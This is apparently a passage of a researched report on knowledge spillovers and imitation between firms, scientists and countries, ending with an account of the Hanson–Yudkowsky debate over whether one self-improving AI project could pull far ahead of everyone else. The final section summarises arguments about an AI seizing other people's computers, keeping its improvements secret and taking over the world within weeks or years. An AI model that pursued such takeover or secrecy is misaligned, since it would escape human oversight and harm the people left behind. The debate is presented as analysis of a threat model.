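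Two other laboratories, one British and one French, were at most six months behind Origin with a more advanced version of the laser. They had apparently not thought of the simpler version.

Companies usually hear about their rivals' projects while the work is still going on. Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) uses a 2014 survey from Flanders, Belgium, that asked similar questions. Of 423 small and medium-sized firms that did research, 65 percent said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, on average after about 15 months. Leaks therefore seem no faster than before the internet. The comparison is rough, because only 82 firms gave a time, many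 found the question hard, and neither survey could count leaks that the firm never noticed.

Flemish firms whose decisions had leaked were about 17 percentage points more likely to report that someone had imitated their products or processes, after adjusting for differences such as size, age and industry. The economists got a similar result using only the leakage predicted by the number of outside consultants on a firm's premises and the general level of leakage in its industry. But products may also be easier to copy in industries where more information leaks, so it remains somewhat uncertain whether the leaks caused the imitation.

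### Finding out how

According to Mansfield, the details of a new product or process generally reach rivals within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports a longer delay for citations between American firms, most commonly 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations probably take longer because they appear only after the second firm has used the knowledge and published something of its own.

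Origin's first full journal article came out in June 1970. A member of the laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves that you did the work but never gives enough detail for others to repeat it. Visits were more useful, though some hosts showed only part of their apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what mattered would not think to ask about it. One scientist claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Von Hippel notes that much specialised know-how in industry is not published.

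A leader can also mislead followers without meaning to. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

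### Rebuilding the skills

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. In four of the twelve links Collins traced, someone had worked at another laboratory for a time. Physicists twice tried to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

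They lacked tacit knowledge, and much later Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser draws its pulse from a large, heavy capacitor. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long the wires are, so people who worked from one naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which left a long wire up to the top electrode. A long wire has more inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser would not fire with too much inductance. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

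A physicist who had already built one of the simpler TEA lasers could build another in a few days, so someone copying the laser for the first time must have spent most of their time learning how. Teaching others took time too. One of the inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that demand for talks and conference appearances had halted development for a full year.

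Collins admits that this case suits his argument unusually well. The field was new, so physicists had not picked up its tacit knowledge as students, and much of that knowledge was visible in the apparatus. Written instructions can also improve. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that planned to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

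### Why followers do their own research

Absorptive capacity, a group's ability to understand and use outside knowledge, comes largely from doing research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, built this into an equation for a firm's knowledge z:

z = M + γ × (θ × S + T)

M is the firm's own research, and S is the research of the other firms in its industry. A fraction θ of S leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities. Absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of the leaked research and T that the firm can use, and it rises with M. If γ is zero, the firm learns nothing from others, however much they leak.

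Suppose a firm can use 20 percent of the research that leaks from its rivals if it does 10 units of research itself, and 30 percent if it does 20. The rest of its industry does 100 units, and T is zero. If a tenth of that research leaks, the firm has 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 units of knowledge with the smaller effort and 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 23 with the larger, a gain of 11. If half of it leaks, the firm has 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 units with the smaller effort and 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 35 with the larger, a gain of 15. The 10 extra units of research therefore add more to the firm's knowledge when more of its rivals' research leaks.

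Leakage also makes a firm's own research less profitable, because rivals learn more from it. Economists had traditionally considered only this effect and concluded that leakage discourages research. Cohen and Levinthal showed that the incentive to do research in order to absorb leaks can be larger, in which case firms in a leaky industry do more research. Their argument depends on γ rising with M, because firms that could absorb leaks without doing research would not have this incentive. Their regressions supported the view that the ease of learning changes how firms' research responds to leakage.

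Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that firms that spend more on research tend to adopt technology developed elsewhere sooner. Countries that do more research in an industry also tend to start making its new products sooner, even when they did not invent them. Good management or ready money could explain part of this, since either would help a firm both do research and adopt new machines. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel use the idea of absorptive capacity to examine whether countries catch up with each other or drift apart. A country that gives up research to rely on other countries' discoveries may gradually lose the ability to use them.

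### Getting the equipment and making it work

The TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for items that any laser laboratory would already have. In other fields, equipment can be the main obstacle, as it is for AI developers without enough computing power. Mansfield found that the size of the investment an innovation requires affects how fast it spreads, and that a shortage of the new machine can delay buyers, as happened with the Boeing 707.

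A follower can sometimes skip the earlier steps by buying the finished product. One British laboratory that failed to build a TEA laser bought one from a Canadian manufacturer. It could then do its experiments, but it did not learn from the purchase how to build the next laser.

A group with the right parts may still fail to copy an advance. A British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work or find out why, and gave up. Laboratories that had succeeded sometimes had little more control over their lasers. One scientist said that the big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. A developer of the more advanced version had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Without a reliable theory, a builder can't tell from a failed test which part to change.

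### How long imitation takes and what it costs

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) measured the combined cost and time of these steps for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. They counted every cost of legally developing and introducing an imitation, including research, a prototype, factory equipment and the start of marketing. On average, the imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long, but both figures varied widely. For about half the products, the imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as the original. For about half, it took either less than 40 percent as long as the original or longer than the original.

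Fourteen of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so their figures are the innovators' own estimates. All the products were recent in 1981, and computer-aided design and global suppliers may have changed the ratios since. The Flemish survey is much newer but measured time, not cost. In that survey, 46 percent of the firms said someone had imitated their products or processes in the past ten years. The 97 firms that gave a time reported an average of 19 months from launch to imitation, and 42 of them reported 18 months or more.

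The American ratio measures time from the start of the imitator's work, so the leader's lead also depends on when that work begins. Suppose a firm launches a product 40 months after deciding to develop it, and a rival needs 70 percent as long, or 28 months. If the rival starts on the day of the launch, the lead is 28 months. If the rival hears of the project 15 months in and starts at once, it finishes in month 43, three months behind. That estimate is optimistic for the rival, which has no product to take apart before the launch. If it needs the full 40 months, it finishes 15 months behind.

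### When one mistake spoils the rest

Rivkin (2000) argued in *Imitation of Complex Strategies* that a successful strategy may be hard to copy even if rivals can see it and have the resources to follow it. Rivkin modeled a strategy as a set of choices, and varied both the number of choices and how much the value of each depends on the others.

Suppose a manufacturing process involves fifty choices, and a follower copies each correctly with probability 0.98. The follower gets all fifty right about 36 percent of the time (0.98^50). If the probability is 0.9, that falls to about 0.5 percent. When each choice contributes independently to the result, a few errors do little harm, since the follower still gets about 98 percent of the benefit in the first case and 90 percent in the second. But when the choices interlock, one wrong choice can spoil the effect of many right ones.

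Followers can try to find and correct their mistakes, but this also becomes much harder when copying is less accurate. Suppose that each of the fifty choices has one alternative and that the process fails until every choice is right. At 98 percent accuracy, the follower makes one mistake on average, and it can find a single mistake in at most 50 trials by changing one choice at a time. At 90 percent, it makes five on average, and there are about 2.1 million possible sets of five wrong choices.

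Correcting one mistake usually improves a real process a little, which makes the search easier, but step-by-step improvement can also get stuck. Suppose a factory saves money by keeping few spare parts, which works only because its suppliers deliver every day. A rival that tests one change at a time will reject both, because it will run out of parts if it only cuts its stocks and gain nothing from only paying for daily deliveries.

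Interlocking choices may also affect which parts of a strategy rivals try to copy. *Partial Imitation of Competitors due to Asymmetries in Internal Interdependencies* (Balachandran and Clement, 2024) studies professional video game tournaments. It argues that competitors who imitate the same rival often copy different parts of its strategy, because each tends to leave out a part that would interact differently with the rest of its own strategy than it does with the rest of the rival's.

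Complexity makes copying harder for everyone, but more so for strangers than for the inventor's colleagues. The table shows how often each would copy every choice correctly, if a colleague gets each choice right with probability 0.98 and a stranger with probability 0.9.

| Interlocking choices | Colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 81% |
| 20 | 67% | 12% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.2% | almost never |

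With 2 choices both usually succeed, and with 300 both nearly always fail. The colleague's advantage in percentage points is largest in between. Sorenson, Rivkin and Fleming (2006) make essentially this argument in *Complexity, networks and knowledge flow*. People close to the source receive a fairly accurate account and can fill the gaps by experiment, while people farther away have too many gaps to fill. The researchers tested the idea on patents by comparing how often people close to an invention and people farther away cited it, with closeness measured by firm and, separately, by location. The difference was greatest for inventions of moderate complexity.

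*Reproducing Knowledge* uses a computer simulation to compare a firm that repeats its own success in a new place with a rival that imitates it. At moderate complexity, the firm can repeat the success while the rival struggles, provided the firm knows more than the rival about why it succeeded the first time. This advantage could help a leader expand before rivals catch up.

### What keeps an advance local

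The best-supported condition is that the advance depends on tacit skill. Collins found physicists who tried to build the laser from published accounts and failed until they had contact with someone who had built one. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner found that, for about one product in seven, imitation cost companies at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that its patents did not disclose. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which is high when a vibrating crystal loses little energy. Western laboratories did not repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

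Patents also make imitation harder, though they give strong protection in only a few industries. The firms in the 1981 study estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitation by about 30 percent for prescription drugs, 10 percent for chemicals, and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991) found that patents also tend to raise the cost and time of imitation among Swiss firms. Flemish firms with more patents per employee reported less imitation. But 60 percent of the successful patented products in the American sample were imitated within four years. The firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months in about half the cases, and by four years or more in about 15 percent. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) found that firms rated patents as much weaker protection than a head start and production experience.

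An advance is also likely to stay local if potential followers do little research of their own. The evidence for this covers many firms and countries but is mostly correlational. The evidence that moderate complexity keeps an advance local is weaker, because it comes from simulations and from patent citations, which may not show who learned what from whom.

The hardest condition to test is whether other groups don't know an advance is possible, since nobody can ask firms about discoveries they have never heard of. The Canadian laser stayed secret for two years, but two other laboratories had nearly developed a more advanced version on their own. In ordinary industry, rivals usually seem to hear of a project within about a year and a half, although 35 percent of the Flemish firms reported no leak.

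## What happened when the flow of knowledge was blocked or opened

Firms that learn a lot from others tend to differ in other ways from firms that learn little, so comparing them does not show how much difference the outside knowledge made. No one has run an experiment that cuts laboratories off at random, so economists use natural experiments, which are events such as a war or a badly drafted law that changed some people's access to knowledge much more than other people's.

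### The break in science after 1914

Before the First World War, scientists everywhere read German journals, and Germans had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The war split the leading scientific countries between the Allies and the Central Powers. When it ended, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the entry stamps in Harvard's library to measure how long foreign journals took to arrive. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the First World War, about 500 in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Organisers then excluded Germans from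 every congress in 1919 and from about 85 percent in 1920.

The share of scientists' references that went to recent work from the enemy camp soon fell by about 85 percent, relative to the share that went to work from their own country. Most probably did not know about the newer research, since they did not cut their citations to the enemy's pre-war work in the same way. Some may still have read enemy research and refused to cite it.

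The economists measured the loss by comparing fields that had relied on the enemy's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to the other camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. The estimates, based on 8,734 university scientists, imply that after 1914 the biochemists each published 0.15 fewer papers a year, or 33 percent fewer, than if they had kept pace with the biologists. Italian physicists, who depended unusually heavily on the other camp, published 55 percent less than they would have in a field that relied only on leading research from home.

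Access to the very best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of foreign papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. In a field like American biochemistry, a scientist's yearly chance of publishing work that led to a Nobel nomination fell from about one in a thousand to almost zero.

One weakness of this evidence is that war disrupts research in many ways. Professors lost students to the army, and many chemists worked on poison gas. Iaria and colleagues allowed for anything that affected a whole group in a given year, such as all Allied chemists, and got similar results when they left chemists out. Obituaries also showed no higher death rate among scientists who had relied on foreign research.

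A more serious problem is that scientists who had relied on research from friendly countries also seem to have published less, with a decline about half as large as that of scientists who had relied on enemy research. The difference between the two declines is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level in the main estimates, but under the strictest controls it is significant for two of the three definitions of leading research. Some decline would be expected in the first group because journals from friendly countries also arrived late, but a general disruption of internationally minded fields could produce a similar pattern. The evidence that isolation reduced output is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figure of 33 percent.

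### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the patent office to keep an invention secret if publishing it might endanger public safety or defence. The office suspended the application and ordered the inventor to tell nobody, and the penalties for disobeying soon included two years in prison. It issued more than 11,000 such orders during the war, covering inventions such as radar, code machines and synthetic rubber. In November 1945 it lifted nearly all of them at once.

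Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how secrecy orders on patent applications affected later invention. Officials picked important inventions, and the secret patents later received, on average, more than one and a half times as many citations as others in the same class and year. Comparing secret and ordinary patents directly would therefore mislead. Gross instead used differences in how long the orders lasted. An order on a 1940 application could last five years, while one on a 1945 application lasted only months. He measured how the gap between secret patents and others of the same class and year changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

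Among firms that did no contract research for the government's wartime science agency, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after this adjustment. There was no detectable effect for contractors, perhaps because they could get permission to show secret inventions to trusted partners. There was also no effect in the full sample, which is a reason for some suspicion, but another check supports the result. Secrecy reduced citations by other inventors but not owners' citations to their own patents, as expected, since owners could always read them.

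The loss was mostly temporary. Longer secrecy reduced citations in patents dating from three or four years after the original invention, but the difference then faded. Other inventors eventually built on the secret inventions, but a few years' worth of improvements seems to be missing. Patents did not list citations until 1947, so Gross could not count citations in patents granted during the war.

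The orders also kept products off the market, which makes it hard to say how much of the loss came from missing information. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. So during the war, a rival might have been unable either to read about a secret compound or to buy a sample and analyse it.

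Secrecy seems to have kept the inventions out of print. Before 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in other patents, or in the books scanned by Google, than new words from ordinary patents. In 1945 the use of words from the secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. This test can't detect spying, and it excludes the atomic bomb project. A private firm would also find it harder to keep a secret than the wartime government did, because it can't order others who make the same invention to keep quiet.

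The orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms with many secret patents in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without government research contracts reacted most. Some firms may have continued the research and only stopped applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is less likely because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

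### Bell has to license its patents

In 1956 the Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, made nearly all its equipment and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. The government had sued in 1949 to break it up. The suit was settled by a consent decree that left Bell whole but made it license all its existing patents without royalties and barred it from every industry except telecommunications. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. More than half were useful mainly outside telecommunications.

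*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later citations to Bell's patents with citations to closely matched patents with other owners. It found a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's. A 2017 version of the study puts the increase at 17 percent over the first five years, or about 1,000 extra citations by other companies, which is one for every eight patents. Start-ups and individual inventors cited the patents 32 percent more, and large, old companies only about 6 percent more. Small firms are generally worse at negotiating licences, so free access probably helped them most.

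None of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Competitors could now use Bell's inventions for free, but they had almost nobody to sell to. An owner who controls the customers can therefore keep an advance partly local even when rivals are free to use it.

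The decree did not reveal much new knowledge, since anyone could already read Bell's patents. What changed was mainly the right to use them.

The main weakness is that the decree also kept Bell out of other industries, so some newcomers there may have invested because they knew Bell could not compete with them. The economists say that Bell had not been active in those markets, but without the decree a start-up might still have feared that it would enter.

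The 17 percent is in the middle of the range that Watzinger and colleagues report from other studies of removing patent rights. When courts invalidated patents, follow-on invention rose by about 50 percent. But someone had thought these patents worth fighting over in court, so they probably blocked more invention than the average patent does. Studies in biotechnology and chemistry found increases of 10 to 20 percent, and a study of gene patents found no effect.

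Bell built less on its own patents afterwards, but this fall was smaller than the rise elsewhere. Regulators set Bell's rate of return, so it had less to lose than an ordinary company. A firm that depends on its patents for income might cut its research much more if it had to give them away.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, said the lawsuit allowed the American semiconductor industry "to really get started". But he credited people leaving Bell Labs as well as licences. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left to start a company in Palo Alto, and Gordon Teal went to Texas Instruments.

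### Publishing applications after 18 months

Until the end of the 1990s, the American patent office normally published an invention only when it granted the patent. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 generally required it to publish applications 18 months after filing, which brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half on average. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with "twin" European patents that the act did not affect.

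After the change, American patents received more citations and received them sooner. Some of the extra speed is automatic, because inventors could hardly cite applications before they were allowed to see them. The other results are more informative. Very similar patents overlapped less technologically, distant but related patents overlapped more, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Inventors seem to have noticed earlier that someone else had solved their problem, stopped duplicating the work and picked up more ideas from neighbouring fields.

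An earlier version of *Patent Publication and Innovation* reports that the firms that gained most access to others' work increased their research spending relative to other firms, even though earlier disclosure might have discouraged research by helping imitators. Before the act, how long an invention stayed hidden depended on how slowly the office granted patents, which varied between technologies. The relative increase was 4 percent for firms whose delays had been one standard deviation longer. This comparison between firms does not show whether total research spending rose. The comparison with Europe is also limited, because anything else that changed for American patents but not for their twins could have contributed.

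Early publication also sped up voluntary licensing. After the act, biomedical firms signed licences about 10 months sooner, according to *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*.

### Stopping people from leaving

An employer can also try to keep knowledge from leaving by retaining the people who have it. A non-compete agreement forbids employees to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. Michigan had long refused to enforce these agreements, but a 1985 antitrust law ended that policy, apparently by accident. This makes the change useful for economists to study, because employers probably had not lobbied for it in response to a wave of departures.

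Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors in Michigan moved between employers less once courts could enforce non-competes. They compared the change in job moves there with the change in other states and adjusted for Michigan's large car industry, but one state's experience is still limited evidence. The study also measured job moves rather than the flow of knowledge, and inventors who stay in their jobs may still share what they know with friends at other companies.

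*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industries, and that those who switched earned less, which suggests that they could no longer use some of what they knew. Inventors also became more likely to move to states where courts don't enforce non-competes. A non-compete may therefore protect a firm from nearby rivals but send some of its knowledge to a rival farther away.

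American law on non-competes differs from state to state. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, a national competition agency, issued a rule that would have banned most of them, but a court in Texas blocked it that August. The commission removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026. *Non-Compete Enforcement Is Getting More Complicated. Why?* (Banse, 2026) reports that the commission has gone back to pursuing individual cases. Vaquill AI's *Non-compete enforceability by state* lists five states that, by October 2026, refused to enforce almost all employee non-competes: California, Minnesota, North Dakota, Oklahoma and, for contracts since July 2025, Wyoming. But UB Greensfelder's *FTC Enforcement and State-Level Reforms Signal a New Era for Non-Compete Agreements* explains that Wyoming makes exceptions for executives and for the protection of trade secrets, so non-competes there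 may still restrict the people whose knowledge a rival would most want.

### Why the losses differ

The estimates measure different things, so a 33 percent fall in papers can't be compared directly with a 17 percent rise in citations. But it makes sense that the largest effect followed the break of 1914, when scientists lost most of their contact with entire research communities, including journals, conferences and probably much private conversation. A wartime secrecy order hid one invention, and inventors could still read about thousands of others. The Bell decree and the 18-month rule changed access to documents that were already public or soon would be.

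How long the block lasts probably matters too. Inventors caught up with the secret patents within several years of the war. But the fields that had relied on enemy science had not recovered their relative position by 1930, even though by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war. Perhaps a field cut off from outside research for a decade also trains a generation of students without it. The data can't confirm this, and those fields may have fallen behind for other reasons by then.

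When scientists lost access to foreign research after 1914, the more productive half lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half, although the less productive half lost more relative to what they had published before. Good scientists apparently made more use of foreign discoveries, as one would expect if doing research builds the ability to absorb outside knowledge. Having good people is therefore no reason for a group to assume it can do without outsiders.

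### What a sealed-off group stops hearing

The break of 1914 stopped knowledge from flowing in both directions. A firm that keeps its own work secret can still read what others publish, so it should lose less than the biochemists did. But a firm can get some outside knowledge only by giving something back. The steel minimills traded know-how only with firms that shared their own in return, and a scientist who may not discuss current work has less to offer at a conference. Secrecy also prevents others from improving a firm's inventions, so the firm has fewer improvements to learn from.

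Suppose a group advances by 12 units a year, 4 from its own research and 8 from what it learns outside. Its rival also advances by 12, of which 1 comes from the group. If the group seals itself off and loses a quarter of what it learns outside, it advances by 10 a year and the rival by 11, so the group falls behind. Now suppose the group produces 8 units itself and learns 4 outside, while the rival gets 4 of its 12 from the group. If the group seals itself off and again loses a quarter of what it learns outside, it advances by 11 and the rival by 8, at least until the rival finds another source. Secrecy widens a lead only if the rival loses more than the group does, which is more likely when the group produces much of the useful knowledge in its field.

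Gross also argues that firms under compulsory secrecy lose information that could help their research. Because their competitors lose it too, an established firm may earn money from its old products for longer, and its profits could rise even as the whole field slows down.

The American biochemists' loss was at least roughly in line with how much they had relied on outsiders. The share of their leading references that came from the other camp was 26 percentage points higher than the biologists', and their output fell by 33 percent relative to the biologists'. One pair of fields can't establish a rule, and citations are only a rough guide to how much of a group's progress comes from outside knowledge. But this comparison gives no sign that the biochemists could easily replace what they had lost.

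### From countries and industries to one firm

Results for whole countries can overstate what one isolated firm would lose. When German journals stopped arriving in the United States, an American biochemist couldn't learn what was in them from colleagues, who didn't have them either. If a firm stops its engineers from attending conferences, they can still hear the news from suppliers, consultants and new recruits. But a firm that lost all contact would probably suffer more than a country, for the same reason that small countries depend more on outside knowledge than large ones do.

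The secrecy orders provide evidence about individual firms, but the secrecy was unusual. A firm that chooses to keep a process secret can still use it and sell what it makes, whereas a firm under a wartime order often could not sell the invention at all. Such a firm may have retreated from a field more because it lost sales than because it lost knowledge, so its reaction is little evidence of how much voluntary secrecy harms a firm.

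An individual firm might have gained from its own non-competes even if Michigan as a whole lost. If only one employer has them, it keeps its own engineers and can still hire everyone else's. After 1985 every employer in the state could use them, so a firm that found it easier to keep its staff also found it harder to recruit from its neighbours.

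## The dispute over whether one AI project could pull far ahead

A firm that stops exchanging knowledge with others usually loses some of what it would have learned from them, which limits how far ahead it can get. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI project could escape this limit by improving itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their blog posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" means an AI's very rapid rise in ability as it improves itself.

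Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that growth would speed up sharply. They disagreed about whether this growth would be local, staying within one group that keeps its gains, or global, shared by many groups. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Towards the end, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point" seemed to be locality.

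### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving each other. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It continues this way until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

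The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team built many of them. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of almost everyone else and used its tools to develop better ones, but it did not become radically more productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

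Hanson doubted that a few more big ideas would have saved the team. He thought that even traveling through time to see modern software would not have helped it much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The Cornish steam engines improved in much the same way.

Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure differently. He thought the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor's output improves its own ability to produce. A mouse helps an engineer work faster but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, while an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. If he is right, Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI. It also doesn't show whether secrecy would have helped, since Engelbart demonstrated his inventions in public and UberTool would have hidden them.

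### What makes the gaps between competitors wide or narrow

Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best of several competitors gets ahead. Gaps widen when competitors start with unequal resources, when one win makes the next easier, or when the first to arrive can take something valuable with little effort. They narrow when firms need each other's products, because the winner's suppliers gain too.

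More competitors can shrink the best firm's lead over the second best while widening its lead over the average firm. Suppose each firm's product gets a quality score, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. With three firms, the best scores 75 on average and the second best 50. With nine firms, they score 90 and 80. The best firm's lead over the second falls from 25 points to 10, but its lead over the average firm rises from 25 to 40. More competitors would not close the gap between the top two firms if a few ideas were vastly better than the rest. The ratio between the best and the second best is the same on average for any number of firms under the distribution that Eaton and Kortum used for the quality of ideas.

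Hanson called a design "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose a single choice is worth 100 points and each firm gets it right half the time. Any two firms will then be 100 points apart half the time. If quality depends instead on 100 separate choices worth one point each, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and nearly every firm will score between 35 and 65. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes most innovation as many little things with a few bigger ones.

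He gave most weight to information leaks and shared standards. Leaks let competitors copy the best design, and standards help them use what they learn. A phone maker that hears of a rival's better battery can benefit sooner if its phones take the same kind. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He wrote that competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance, and that those with different values are less likely to share what they know. He also pointed out that many groups can use the same good design, but an AI that takes over other people's computers may be able to stop anyone else from using them.

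Hanson thought that history favoured widely shared growth. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a post from June 2008, he counted four jumps to faster growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The first to adopt each new way of growing gained an advantage, but the advantage seemed to get smaller each time. He suggested three reasons:

- Fewer generations now pass while the economy doubles in size. If a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of that time, its holders have fewer generations in which to displace others.
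- Groups that can share information do not need to displace each other for an innovation to spread. Chimpanzees could not copy what made humans successful, but hunters could take up farming.
- Groups that depend on each other tend to grow together. Britain began the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders.

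Four cases are a small sample, and Hanson himself estimated a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue as before. Industry also spread less evenly than the British example suggests, as shown by the widening income gaps that Buera and colleagues describe. A reader's comment under *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that rivals can usually take a new machine apart, but can hardly do the same to an AI whose code stays on its owner's server.

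In December Hanson stated his forecast in a form that depends less on the historical trend. He expected the next jump to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information resembled those between humans and chimpanzees more than those around farming and industry. Yudkowsky argued that the barriers for AI would be more like those between humans and chimpanzees.

### Why an AI's improvements might stay put

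Yudkowsky set out this case in his post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He began with what an AI has learned, which he called cognitive content. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug into a new program, so each program had to learn for itself. Yudkowsky expected this to remain true for a long time, even between AIs with identical code. If two such AIs see an apple and each builds further ideas on its own concept of it, they are in effect thinking in different languages. Differences in design make translation harder still. Cheaper computing also makes it easier to pass on the raw data and repeat the learning instead.

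Yudkowsky reasoned similarly about changes to an AI's code. He argued that an AI could alter its own program much more easily than it could sell the alteration to an AI with a different program. It could sell a general algorithm, but only to a buyer that understood the algorithm well enough to build it in. Such a buyer could already do AI research, and Yudkowsky thought rapid self-improvement would probably start somewhere before there were many such AIs. Until then, an AI's improvements, and any further improvements they led to, would stay with it. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the other AIs would lack absorptive capacity.

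Yudkowsky's last argument was that humans would be left behind even if AIs traded knowledge freely. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, and nobody can install a better algorithm in a brain. He compared humans to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating humans. Those institutions might let people keep what they own, but would not help them use the new knowledge.

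How long one project could keep its gains also depends on secrecy. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI might take over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that the argument would still work if it took two years. Hanson then suggested that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but not unheard of. The Canadian laser laboratory kept a secret that long, but companies usually hear of their rivals' projects sooner. A project that needs two years of secrecy is therefore taking a considerable risk.

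### Why no country has run away from the rest

Yudkowsky returned to locality in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking why the country that knows the most doesn't get further and further ahead if existing knowledge helps people produce more. He answered that improvements made in one country soon reach others. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by 3 percent because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. This kind of spread would not limit the lead of an AI whose improvements to itself reached no one else. Some historical evidence supports the argument, since regions that had little contact with each other did develop very different levels of technology. In 1492, for example, nobody in the Americas had ocean-going ships or iron smelting.

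The comparison with countries also shows that isolation can set a leader back. In Eaton and Kortum's model, even the United States fell far behind when it was cut off from foreign ideas. To pull ahead, a closed AI project would therefore have to produce more on its own than it lost by learning less from others.

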